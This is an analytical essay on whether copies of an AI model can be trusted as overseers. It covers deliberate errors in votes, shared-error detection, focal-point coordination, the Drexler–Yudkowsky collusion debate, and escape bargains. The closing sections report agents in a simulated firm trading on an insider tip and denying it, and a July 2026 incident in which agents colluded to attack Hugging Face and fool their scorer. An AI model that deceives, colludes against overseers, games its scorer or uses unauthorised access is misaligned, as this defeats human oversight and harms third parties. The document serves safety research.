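How much splitting reduces performance depends on how closely the parts are connected. In the experiments with suggested answers, separate contexts lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 86.0% to 81.8%. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna as a single agent and with three general methods of splitting work among several agents. On command-line tasks, where each step builds on earlier ones, the single agent succeeded 77.1% of the time and the split versions 69.1% to 73.1%. On everyday assistant tasks, the single agent scored 62.3 and the split versions 62.8 to 67.2. Splitting can also help substantially. When *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) removed the division of labour from a system that operates phone apps, success on longer tasks fell by 26.1 percentage points.

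Yuan and colleagues explain the difference by drawing each task as a network of steps, with a link wherever one step needs the result of another. Work splits well at a bridge, a link whose removal would divide the network in two, because little has to pass between the parts. This structure also determines how much a copy can learn about the larger question. Where the parts are closely connected, as in a large program, each copy needs to know a good deal about the rest to do its work well, and can use that knowledge to see where an error would be useful. Small contexts therefore provide protection with the least sacrifice on tasks like dating two bands, and with the most on tasks where a capable model's help is hardest to replace.

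*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found an even wider range. Compared with a single agent, teams did up to 80.8% better on financial analysis and up to 70% worse on planning tasks in which each step constrains the next. The results also show why designers want at least one node in the tree to see more than a leaf does. Errors multiplied 17.2 times in teams that merged outputs without checking them, but 4.4 times in teams where a central coordinator checked them first.

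### The copies that see more

A coordinator of this kind is usually another copy of a model, and it has enough information to identify which errors would be useful. So does the copy that writes the subquestions, which can mislead even if every subanswer is true. For example, it could write "Has the shop ever used the photo service?" instead of "What was this payment for?" Honest copies would then answer "yes", and the payment would go into the accounts as a business expense.

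If copies combine 1,000 subanswers ten at a time, there are 100 combining steps at the first level, ten at the second and one at the top. With five votes on each subanswer and each combining step, copies with a wider view give only 555 answers, compared with 5,000 from the leaves. But five deliberate errors at the top settle the final answer, whatever happened below. Making the leaves narrower also gives the combining steps more to do. In Santos's pilot, when a single worker handled all five steps, the first error was typically in deciding which country's rules applied. With five narrow workers, it was typically in the final decision, which depended on all the others.

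Copies that combine subanswers have less room to deceive in one respect, because the subanswers they receive are on record. If they answer "no" after receiving the dates 1996 and 2004, anyone who reads the record can see the mistake, but only someone who looks up the band can expose a false date at a leaf. When the combination is mechanical, it doesn't need a model. The shopkeeper's spreadsheet adds up the receipts, and in MAKER an ordinary program passed each position to the next step. But many questions worth splitting end in a judgment that a spreadsheet can't make, such as whether a set of findings adds up to a safe design. In those cases, the copies at the top know enough to choose a useful error and have enough latitude to defend it.

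## What agreement among copies shows

A shopkeeper who asks five copies of an AI model about a receipt learns how the votes split as well as which answer won. A unanimous vote is stronger evidence than a four-to-one vote if all errors are honest and independent. But if the copies sometimes err deliberately, a unanimous vote can be weaker evidence than a divided one, and it can weaken further as the number of copies grows.

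### Unanimity and common causes

Take a yes-or-no question. As before, every copy deliberately gives the wrong answer on a fraction q of questions, and on the rest each copy errs independently with probability p. A vote of n copies can then be unanimous because they all err deliberately (probability q), because they all make the same honest mistake (probability (1 − q)pⁿ), or because they are all right (probability (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ). By Bayes' rule, the chance that a unanimous answer is wrong is the probability of a wrong unanimous vote divided by the probability of any unanimous vote:

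P(wrong, given unanimity) = [q + (1 − q)pⁿ] / [q + (1 − q)(pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ)].

With q = 1% and p = 10%, this gives the following figures.

| Copies | Chance of a unanimous vote | Chance that a unanimous answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 59% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 36% | 2.8% |
| 20 | 13% | 7.7% |
| 50 | 1.5% | 66% |

In the last row, the fifty copies deliberately err on 100 out of every 10,000 questions, and all those votes are unanimous. On the other 9,900, each copy is right 90% of the time, so all fifty are right on only about 51 questions (0.9⁵⁰ is roughly 0.5%). That makes about 151 unanimous votes, of which 100 are wrong. Fifty independent honest copies would hardly ever all agree, so when fifty copies do agree, a common cause is the more likely explanation.

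The majority of fifty copies is still wrong on about 1% of questions, so the extra copies have not made the vote less reliable. But nearly all of those errors are now among the unanimous votes, which make up only 1.5% of the total. A shopkeeper could check the receipts with unanimous votes by hand and find almost every deliberate error. With five copies, that would mean checking 59% of the receipts.

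Under these assumptions, a single dissenting vote is reassuring because it rules out a deliberate error. A four-to-one vote is wrong 0.14% of the time, about a twelfth as often as a unanimous one.

In *Too good to be true* (2016), Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues worked out the same effect for police identity parades, in which a witness tries to pick the culprit from a line of people. They took their error rates from a staged-crime experiment, in which witnesses failed to pick the culprit 48% of the time. When the culprit was absent, 80% picked someone anyway, or 13.3% for each of the six people in the line. Gunn and colleagues then supposed that a small share of parades are biased, for example because only the suspect fits the description, and that every witness in a biased parade has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not.

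If half of suspects are guilty and 1% of identity parades are biased, the probability of guilt rises to about 94% after three unanimous witnesses, then falls to 52% after thirteen. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, the probability peaks at five witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues see an early recognition of this problem in a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, which freed any defendant whom all the judges condemned to death.

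A biased identity parade provides no information about guilt, so the probability of guilt falls back towards its initial 50%. A deliberate error is worse for the person counting votes, because it makes the unanimous answer certainly wrong. As the number of copies grows, the probability that a unanimous answer is wrong approaches 100%.

Their last example has no witnesses at all. The Rabin–Miller test, which cryptographic programs use to check that a number is prime, wrongly accepts a composite number at most a quarter of the time. Repeating it k times should reduce that to 4⁻ᵏ. But a stray cosmic ray can flip a bit in the computer's memory and make the program accept every number. If f is the probability that this has happened, the test accepts a composite number with probability

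f + (1 − f)·4⁻ᵏ,

which has the same form as the error rate of a vote with deliberate errors. Gunn and colleagues estimate f at about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ for a program that has been in ordinary memory for a month. That sounds negligible, but it is more than 2⁸⁰ times the error rate that cryptographers aim for when they choose the number of repetitions.

### Why copies agree anyway

The inference from fifty unanimous copies to a common cause works only if honest copies would seldom agree. Let u be the chance that honest copies are unanimous on a question. The chance that a unanimous vote is a deliberate error is then

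q / (q + (1 − q)u).

With fifty independent copies, the chance u that honest copies are unanimous is about 0.5%, and unanimity raises the chance of a deliberate error from 1% to 66%. The chance of a deliberate error rises only to 2% if honest copies are unanimous half the time, and to 1.01% if they are unanimous 99% of the time.

In practice, copies of a model often give nearly the same answers, as with Claude's votes in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* and the repeated verdicts that Li and Hai collected. When copies agree on easy questions, hard questions and questions they misunderstand, their agreement is no reason to suspect deception and little reason to believe the answer.

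*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how well agreement among a model's answers predicts that they are correct. In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants put exam questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models 50 times each, collecting 265,000 answers. Agreement predicted correctness only weakly. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, only slightly below the 52% over all the questions. Claude Opus 4.7 showed a similar pattern in a smaller test, with 36% of its high-agreement answers wrong and 42% overall. Some of these errors may be faults in the answer key.

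Part of the agreement had little to do with scientific knowledge. When Ding shuffled the four options on 48 of the questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in every order only 56% of the time. If a model prefers certain positions, fifty answers can agree even when none of them is based on knowledge. Shuffling the options is an easy way to expose this kind of agreement, but it can miss deliberate errors, because a model can choose a wrong answer by its content and select it in any position.

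Agreement among copies of a larger model is not necessarily more informative. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sampled answers to trivia and science questions from Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. It called an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer was wrong and all 15 random samples had the same meaning as that answer. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but they made about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. In the Hanabi experiment, copies of the better models likewise shared a larger proportion of their errors.

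Li and Hai show that near-unanimous approval among honest models can count against a proposal if the models' errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones. A very large majority may then be more typical of a bad proposal than of a good one, and the best rule would reject proposals with too many approvals as well as those with too few. If the two correlations are equal, more approvals are always better evidence that a proposal is good. Among open models from different families, Li and Hai measured average correlations of 0.60 on bad proposals and 0.58 on good ones. This small gap gives little reason to expect that near-unanimous approval will generally count against a proposal, although the gap was larger for some pairs of models.

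### What disagreement reveals

Disagreement reveals whatever affects copies differently, such as a slip in one run's reasoning, an instruction hidden in a page that only one copy has read, or a deception that only some copies reason their way to. But it doesn't show which side is at fault. When Kimi K2.6 played a sales assistant, it withheld an unfavourable policy in 11 of 100 runs before further training and in 90 afterwards. At those rates, five copies would have disagreed about 44% of the time before the training and 41% after it. The minority would usually have been dishonest before the training and honest afterwards. An overseer who investigates disagreements would benefit in both cases, but one who accepts the majority answer would often discard the only honest one after the training.

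This also makes a dissenting vote less reassuring than it was under the earlier assumption that deceptive copies always vote together. If each copy instead gives the correct answer one time in ten on occasions for deception, independently of the others, fifty copies will typically vote about 45 to 5 for the wrong answer. Fifty honest copies with a 10% error rate will typically split about 45 to 5 too, but in favor of the right answer. The splits have exactly the same distribution in both cases, so an overseer cannot tell from the count which case it is, and any clear majority is wrong about 1% of the time whether or not it is unanimous.

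The deception still works almost as well this way, since the wrong answer wins nearly every time. Unlike copies in a bare-majority pattern, these copies don't need messages or assigned roles, but the model would have to know roughly how often honest copies err on similar questions. The 66% figure for fifty unanimous copies therefore applies only when deceptive copies are more consistent than honest ones, which a sufficiently careful model could avoid.

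Some deliberate errors, like the one about the photo-storage receipt, produce no disagreement among the copies. Omissions are even harder to notice, because copies cannot disagree about a fact that none of them mentions.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the answers alone can identify such shared errors. Their setting is a panel of AI judges that give numerical scores. Judge j's score for an answer has three parts,

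scoreⱼ = t + c + uⱼ,

where t is the answer's true quality, c is an error that all the judges share, and uⱼ is judge j's own error. Suppose five judges all give an answer 8 out of 10. The answer may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 while every judge overrates it by 3. Raising t by any amount and lowering c by the same amount leaves every score unchanged. Disagreement between the judges depends only on the uⱼ, so it can be large when the average score is accurate and zero when the average is badly wrong.

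Agreement is even weaker evidence if someone has searched for it. When a model writes K answers and an overseer keeps the one with the highest average score, the search favours answers that benefit from the judges' shared error. Afrin and Shihab prove an upper bound on the resulting overestimate. The bound grows slowly with K, as the square root of log K, but it also rises with the shared error, which the overseer cannot measure from the scores.

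### Methods for detecting shared error

Avoiding the proof's conclusion requires either an outside measurement of the right answer, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor, or a further assumption about how the answers must relate to the truth.

An anchor makes errors of its own. If a supposedly better judge rates an answer one point too low, every judge on the panel seems to overrate it by one point, as if they shared an error. Afrin and Shihab therefore propose using two anchors whose errors are independent. They calculate each panel judge's apparent errors against both anchors and keep only the variation common to both sets of results. Each anchor's own errors affect only one set, so they drop out. The two anchors should work in different ways, for example an exact checking program and a separate AI judge, because two similar language models may well make the same errors.

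With a trustworthy answer key, the simplest method is to count the questions that every model gets wrong, as Chen did. Chen gave models 79 of the GPQA questions twice, once with the four options and once without. At least one model got each question right when the options were given, but every model failed on 10 of the 79 (about 13%) without them. In a large group, at least one model is likely to guess the right option, so multiple-choice tests can hide joint failures that open-ended questions would reveal. A panel of five AI judges graded the open answers, so some of these failures could be grading errors, but Chen also found joint failures on open-ended mathematics questions, which a program graded.

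Gorbett and colleagues used logic instead of an answer key. They gave models pairs of claims in which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, and a researcher can establish this without knowing which claim is false.

The share of pairs on which this happens is a guaranteed minimum for how often both models accept a false claim. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The method certifies those 6 shared errors. In the other 4, at least one model rejected the true claim. If both rejected it, each model is consistent, and their answers look the same as if both were right. Gorbett and colleagues call this a shared flip, and they prove that no higher minimum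 can be guaranteed from the models' verdicts without further assumptions.

Across four data sets and up to 15 open models, the check flagged between 71% and 98% of the false claims that two models both accepted. Much of this success came from the models' tendency to say yes to everything, and with that tendency removed, the figure was between 30% and 78%. Contradictions are thus a useful sign of careless shared errors but are unlikely to expose a deliberate one. A model that deliberately puts the photo-storage payment in the business accounts will answer "yes" when asked whether it is a business expense and "no" when asked whether it is private.

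A different approach is to look for signs of error inside the models. Tan and colleagues confirmed that methods that look only for variation between samples cannot work on self-consistent errors. They measured how often a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 50%. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answering science questions, a detector that measured how much the samples varied in meaning scored 88% on errors that varied and 46% on self-consistent ones. A classifier that read the model's internal activity scored 73% on the self-consistent errors, after training on a separate set of trivia questions. The score rose to 83% when Tan and colleagues also passed the answer to a second model and read that model's activity.

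The second model helped because it often didn't share the first model's errors. Llama 3.1-70B, a much larger model, consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. The multiple-choice surveys of different developers' models found far more overlap, but they counted only questions that both models got wrong, whereas here the larger model may have known many of the answers.

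Gorbett and colleagues looked for false claims that two models both accept. Their detector, a classifier trained on both models' internal activity, scored 82% on the same kind of test when the training and test claims came from the same data set. Of the tenth of claims it ranked as most suspicious, between 31% and 48% were false, depending on the data set, compared with 5% to 18% of claims chosen at random. Its score fell to 64% on data sets it had not been trained on.

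A detector that read only one model did as well as one that read both, and a classifier trained to tell true claims from false ones did better, at 90%. Shared errors therefore seem to have no distinct signature in these models and to be detectable from a single model's internal activity on the claim. That is encouraging for catching honest errors. But these detectors were trained on ordinary mistakes, often on claims where the models were also unsure, and a model that errs deliberately may be quite sure of the right answer.

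### When the evidence for safety is correlated

The same problem arises when people combine many findings into one conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next, more capable model is safe. The result is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the new model is to be scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). They argue that this assessment could be badly overconfident even if no agent deceives anyone and every individual finding is sound.

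In their example, an agent writes ten papers that each give evidence against scheming, but all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose, for illustration, that there is initially a 10% chance that the new model is scheming, and that each study always clears a harmless model but clears a scheming one half the time. If ten independent studies all clear the model, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.01%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong in a way that would make every study clear a scheming model. The chance of scheming is then about 1.1%, a hundred times higher, and further studies based on the same theory would hardly reduce it.

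Human researchers also share theories and methods, and human reviewers share biases. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI agents, which have more in common than human researchers do and can produce far more papers, leaving more dependencies to find. Some dependencies are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique. Others may involve a whole group of papers without showing up between any two of them, much as pairwise correlations do not determine how often a group of models is wrong together. Dependencies can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to influence its own training, all the papers that assumed it could not become unreliable at once.

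Bowkis and colleagues make a conceptual argument and do not measure how strongly the findings of AI researchers are correlated. The studies of question answering make a substantial correlation plausible, but research differs from answering fixed questions because a failed experiment can correct a shared assumption, at least when researchers can safely observe the failure. Bowkis and colleagues point out that safety research often lacks this opportunity, because the first clear sign of a mistake may be the release of a dangerous model.

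Splitting a question into subquestions does not remove the difficulty. Knowing when two bands formed is enough to tell which formed first, but the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities, and these do not determine the probability of the whole. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time, they may fail together anywhere from never to 10% of the time, and whoever combines the findings has to judge where in that range the true rate lies. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing proposals for supervising AI through subquestions have no satisfactory method for this step.

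They suggest borrowing from safety engineering, where some analysts draw networks that record which evidence depends on which assumptions. This helps with the dependencies someone has thought of. They also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which people could check more thoroughly. A separate agent would test the condensed version by trying to predict the original conclusions from it. An agent could instead pick out the most important existing papers, but the assessment would then depend on its judgment of which ones matter.

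## Whether copies can and would act together

An overseer who distrusts agreement among identical copies can make their situations less alike. The shopkeeper could reword the question for each copy, ask one copy to check another's answer, or give each copy a different subquestion. Copies given the same prompt can make the same deliberate error without coordinating, but copies given different prompts may have to find answers that fit together while each sees only its own part, usually without being able to communicate.

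Even if copies are able to act together, whether they would try depends on their goals, and copies with identical weights can still have different goals. If each copy aims to make a certain software company prosper, they all share one goal. But if training disposes every copy to seek a high score for its own run, each may have no interest in the others' scores.

### Choosing alike without communicating

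Rewording alone does little against deliberate errors on a question with two options. Coordinating becomes difficult for the copies when several wrong answers would serve equally well. Suppose the shopkeeper instead asks them to choose one of twenty expense categories, and any of five wrong ones would help the company. To agree on one of the five, the copies need a focal point, an option that several parties pick without communicating because it stands out to all of them.

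The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two people each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if they name the same one. If they chose at random, they would match 1% of the time, but people often settle on 1, 50 or 100. The rules don't favour these numbers, since every match wins the same prize.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on games of this kind and compared them with people. Their measure, the coordination index, is the chance that two players drawn at random from a group chose the same option. If aⱼ of the n players chose option j, then

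coordination index = Σ aⱼ(aⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1)), summed over all options.

Suppose ten players choose among five options, and six pick the first, three the second and one the third. The index is the chance that two players drawn at random made the same choice, here (30 + 6 + 0)/90 = 0.4. Multiplying it by the number of options gives a normalised index of 2. The normalised index is about 1 when players choose at random and equals the number of options when they all agree.

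The questions came from an earlier experiment with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, who chose from short lists such as five times of the week or five colours. Some simply picked an option, some guessed what a partner would pick, and some tried to choose the same option as a partner. Aharon and colleagues put each question to each model 90 times, with the options in three random orders. The table gives the normalised index, averaged over 14 questions per city. The Llama column pools three large models from Meta, and the Qwen column pools two from Alibaba.

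| City and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, match | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, match | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People who simply picked what they liked agreed hardly more often than they would by chance, but they agreed much more often when they tried to match. The models agreed almost as often when simply picking as when trying to match. Their agreement therefore seems to come more from shared habits, like those that make honest errors coincide, than from reasoning about a partner. The source of the agreement hardly matters for a vote, because a habit common to all copies leads them to the same wrong answer as surely as a strategy would.

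Models from one family matched each other substantially more often than models in a mixed group did. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three families, people were clearly better than the models at matching each other on the Nottingham questions. The single-family figures combine different versions of a model, so copies of the same version would presumably match even more often.

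Raising the setting for how long OpenAI's two gpt-oss models reason did not clearly improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. The larger model often wrote an elaborate justification and then used an arbitrary rule such as taking the first option, which fails when each player sees the options in a different order.

Models also find different options salient than people do. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly chose 2000 when guessing a partner's choice, whereas many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. An overseer who tries to anticipate which answer copies will converge on may therefore watch for the wrong one.

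A short hint can create a focal point. When people and models were offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people favoured Florida, whether they were guessing a partner's choice or trying to match it, while models tended to take the first option listed. After Aharon and colleagues added a recommendation to choose the option most unlike the others, the models nearly always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. Two answers then matched about 95% of the time when the models were guessing a partner's choice, but only 57% of the time when they were told to match it. A hidden aim could have the same effect, because it favours whichever wrong answer best serves that aim.

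On a question with five options, a normalised index of 2.5 means that two players match half the time, as they would if about 69% of players chose the same favourite and the rest spread evenly over the other four. Suppose five copies have all decided to err and choose among five wrong answers in this way. At least three would agree on the favourite about 82% of the time, but all five would do so only 16% of the time. The correct answer would lose in any case, but so much disagreement would stand out if it happened often. Five honest copies that err 10% of the time are unanimous on 59% of questions.

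Games like these test only whether players can converge once they have a reason to. The players knew all the options and knew that their partner had the same list. Matching carried no risk, and nobody was looking for deception. A deceptive copy would also have to decide that this was the time to err and expect the other copies to decide the same, since a single wrong answer would be outvoted and may attract attention. The results remove one reason to think silent collusion is impossible, but they are not evidence that models would use this ability against their overseers.

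### When the copies know different things

Copies with different roles or subquestions face a harder coordination problem, because an option that stands out to one may not stand out to another. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) studied this with a word game in *Beyond Sally-Anne*. Two players, each assigned a profession, see the same four words and must pick the same one without communicating. Each profession has one word closely tied to it, a third word is loosely tied to both, and the fourth is a common word unrelated to either. For example, a nurse and a chef might see "syringe", "oven", "gloves" and "house".

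The best choice depends on what each player knows about the other's profession. If both know, they should choose "gloves". If the nurse knows that the partner is a chef but the chef knows nothing about the nurse, the nurse should give up "syringe" and both should choose "oven". If neither knows, only "house" makes sense, since any other choice relies on knowledge the partner lacks. The prompts told both players which of these situations they were in.

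Fourteen models played 90 games each. Even when both players knew everything, most models failed to meet at the expected word in more than half of the games. When only one player knew the other's profession, most models met at the expected word in only 20% to 30% of games. They often failed because the better-informed player didn't account for how little the other knew. When neither player knew the other's profession, most models almost always failed unless they were prompted to consider the partner's knowledge, and even then they succeeded in only 10% to 30% of games.

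Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, meeting at the expected word in nearly every game in which at least one player knew the other's profession. When neither did, it too struggled without help. It had an advantage because Rocca and colleagues had used it to write the scenarios, so its own word associations shaped the game. Still, the gap between it and the smaller models suggests that more capable models coordinate better, and that today's failures are a poor guide to future models.

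Copies that answer subquestions in separate contexts most resemble the players who know nothing about each other, and coordinating is harder for them in one way, because they aren't told what the others know. This supports limiting context. But limiting context protects less when a single false subanswer is enough to change the final answer, because the copies working on other subquestions don't have to join in. It also doesn't help much when one copy checks another's work, because the checker reads the false answer before deciding what to do and only has to recognise the error as useful and let it pass.

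Researchers have begun to study this kind of collusion directly. *More than Independent* (2026) is about focal-point collusion in groups of language models. *For Your Eyes Only* (2026) reports coordination between isolated copies of the same model and examines whether it can be redirected toward a wrong answer.

### The dispute over motive

Copies that can coordinate might still have no reason to. Much of the debate about this concerns AI systems far more capable than any person, and whether overseers could use some of these systems to check others.

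Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, argues that whether several superintelligent systems collude, and so behave as one, depends on circumstances that designers control. He rejects the common assumption that collusion is inevitable, and lists six circumstances that make it easier or harder. The last column of the table applies them to copies of one model voting on the same question.

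| Circumstance | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | Copies of one model in a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Few | Many | Many, but one shared judgment can move them all |
| Effect of a defector | The plan survives | The plan fails | A majority can outvote defectors |
| Similarity | Shared histories and aims | Different histories, opposed aims | Identical weights |
| Communication | Free | Restricted | None, if isolation holds |
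| Decisions | Repeated and visible to others | Single and hard to observe | Usually single |
| Common knowledge of these circumstances | Present | Absent | Partial, since a copy may guess that others exist |

A large number of actors protects the overseer only when they decide separately and each can spoil the plan. Suppose a plan needs the cooperation of eleven systems, and each would independently join with a probability of 90%. If a single refusal ruins the plan, it succeeds 31% of the time, and with fifty systems only 0.5% of the time. If a majority is enough, eleven systems succeed 99.97% of the time, and more systems raise the chance further. If the systems are copies that all make the same decision, the chance is 90% however many there are.

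Drexler therefore recommends using systems with different training, information and jobs. Some would propose answers and others would look for faults, and any one critic could expose a deception. He adds that this design is attractive even apart from preventing collusion, because varied proposals and independent criticism improve answers. He claims only that some arrangements of this kind resist collusion, so examples of others that don't would not refute him.

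He is much less optimistic about copies. He accepts that they will give the same deceptive answer to the same input, and that they might support each other's deceptions even when their inputs differ. For some purposes, he says, a designer has to treat several copies as a single source of information. But he thinks certain restrictions can work on copies too. If they cannot exchange new information, they cannot carry out plans that depend on it, and without a common clock they cannot coordinate the timing of their actions. An overseer can also restart a copy repeatedly from a saved state and vary the questions, which makes some deceptions risky.

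Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks Drexler's approach underestimates the systems. He argues that if twenty systems much more intelligent than people would all do better by cooperating with each other, it is hubris to expect a human-designed arrangement to make them defect. Each system could work out how the others are likely to reason, then cooperate if it expects enough cooperation in return. People could not join the bargain because they cannot predict the systems' reasoning well enough.

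Yudkowsky thinks AI systems don't need similar aims to act together. Suppose two systems each value getting their way at 1 and being shut down at 0. If they work together to escape human control and then toss a coin for the outcome, the plan is worth 0.5 to each, which is better than shutdown. A system would gain nothing only if it valued the other's victory at −1, because the two outcomes would then average 0. Yudkowsky doubts that developers can use current training methods to build two systems with exactly opposite aims.

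*A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* reaches the same conclusion with a simpler argument. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) Two standard explanations of how such systems could trust one another are that they reason in similar ways and that they could inspect each other's code. The essay considers both plausible but unnecessary, because systems with different aims would have ordinary reasons to ally against people.

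The coin-toss calculation leaves out the risk of failure, which Drexler's conditions are meant to increase. If a joint plan succeeds with probability s, it is worth s/2 to each system. A system that would get a reward worth d for exposing the plan does better to expose it if d is greater than s/2. Diverse critics and restricted communication lower s, and an overseer can try to raise d. Yudkowsky expects very capable systems to get round such measures in ways people would not foresee. He admits that he has no proof and that weaker systems might be kept from cooperating, but he doubts that weaker systems could do enough to prevent others from building dangerous ones. Drexler answers that systems with a limited task and limited resources could still be extremely useful, for example in engineering design or planning defences.

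This dispute largely does not apply to copies of one model. Yudkowsky's bargain is difficult mainly because it requires predicting a stranger's reasoning, but a copy can predict how another will answer the same question by looking at its own answer. A reward for exposing a plan is also somewhat less effective, because if every copy decides by the same computation, none can count on being the only one to defect. A reward might still persuade all of them to confess, but if it does not persuade one, it will probably not persuade the others, so asking more copies adds little.

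Copies whose aims concern only their own run can want different outcomes even though they share a disposition, so one copy may gain from another's failure. For example, they would have a reason to compete if each earned a reward for catching errors in another's work. The extent to which models have such aims is an empirical question, and the available evidence comes mostly from agents that could exchange messages.

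### What agents do when they can communicate

*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) bears on whether communication makes models more likely to deceive. It compared single agents with teams of three in a simulated investment firm. The agents received a public recommendation to hold a stock and a private tip about a coming merger. Trading on the tip would be illegal. In a team, one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy, and the third made the trade and reported to the manager. No prompt told the agents to use the tip or to hide it. The study covered seven open models and varied their instructions and the pressure on them.

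| Share of all runs | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Hid the reason and kept denying it when asked | 31.0% | 62.2% |

When the firm's survival was at stake, teams kept up the deception in 87% of runs. Onyame and colleagues also found shared cover stories, which they interpret as strategic deception by the group.

Both figures roughly double, but almost all of the increase in persistent deception comes from the increase in trading. Single agents that traded on the tip kept denying it in 88% of cases, and teams in 91%. The increase in trading doesn't necessarily mean that the agents agreed to break the rules. If each of three agents had a 35.4% chance of favouring the trade, and one in favour were enough to persuade the rest, the team would trade about 73% of the time. The experiment shows that discussion can spread a bad decision through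 a team, so colleagues may fail to restrain each other. It provides little evidence about how the same agents would vote if they could not talk.

In the same study, training the models on general examples of honesty, none of them about insider trading, reduced the share of teams that traded on the tip from 68% to 37% and the share that persisted in deception from 62% to 30%. Shared weights help here, because training that makes one copy more honest does the same for every copy.

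### The July 2026 incident

A far larger case occurred outside any simulation in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, and meant each to work alone. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later sent investigators to the company with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part, although some may have done so only briefly.

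About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased OpenAI research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. So cooperation was not limited to agents with identical weights, but two models from one developer provide much less diversity than Drexler has in mind.

The 90% is not the chance that a randomly chosen copy would join an attack, because the 1,200 agents were a small minority of those launched, and many had come to the board because their tasks were impossible. The test's creators estimate that the task is impossible for roughly 30% to 40% of its target programs. Agents stuck on such a task looked for ways to cheat, and some of them found each other. The 533 had therefore spent hours among other cheating agents, reading the same requests and announcements, which made their inputs similar again after separate tasks had made them different.

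METR used AI agents to sort the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and METR did not have time to check the sorting closely.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn how the test was scored, or gain access to the scorer | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared infrastructure or access | 66 |
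| To explore opportunistically | 44 |
| To carry out work another agent had assigned | 25 |
| To help peers or the group | 21 |

Most agents, then, wanted to pass their own tests. They shared an obstacle, the scorer, more than a goal in the outside world, and a general way of fooling it would have helped them all. In the cases METR saw, agents that considered falsifying their own records wanted to deceive the automated scorer, not the people running the test. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them.

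Self-interest does not explain everything the agents did. Some volunteered for experiments that risked ruining their own task in order to gather information for others, sometimes under pressure from agents that acted as recruiters. One reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Many of these volunteers believed their own chances were already poor, so they had less to lose. METR also found agents sharing discoveries with no clear benefit to themselves, and noticed none that tried to benefit from others' work without contributing. Agents whose aims seem limited to a single run can therefore come to put the group first, which weakens the hope that self-interested copies would expose each other.

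Training may have encouraged this. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and they may have treated requests on the board as instructions. METR did not investigate this explanation. If it is right, the agents were willing to help one another because developers had trained them for legitimate teamwork, and a hidden plan is not needed to explain their behavior.

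At least one agent refused to take part because it concluded that another agent's activity was malicious. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using access it had no right to. These cases show that agents of the same kind, facing similar choices, do not always decide alike. But hundreds of other agents were available, so the attack could continue without the one that refused, which shows why Drexler's condition about defectors matters. A refusal protects the overseer only if it makes the plan fail or alerts someone who can stop it.

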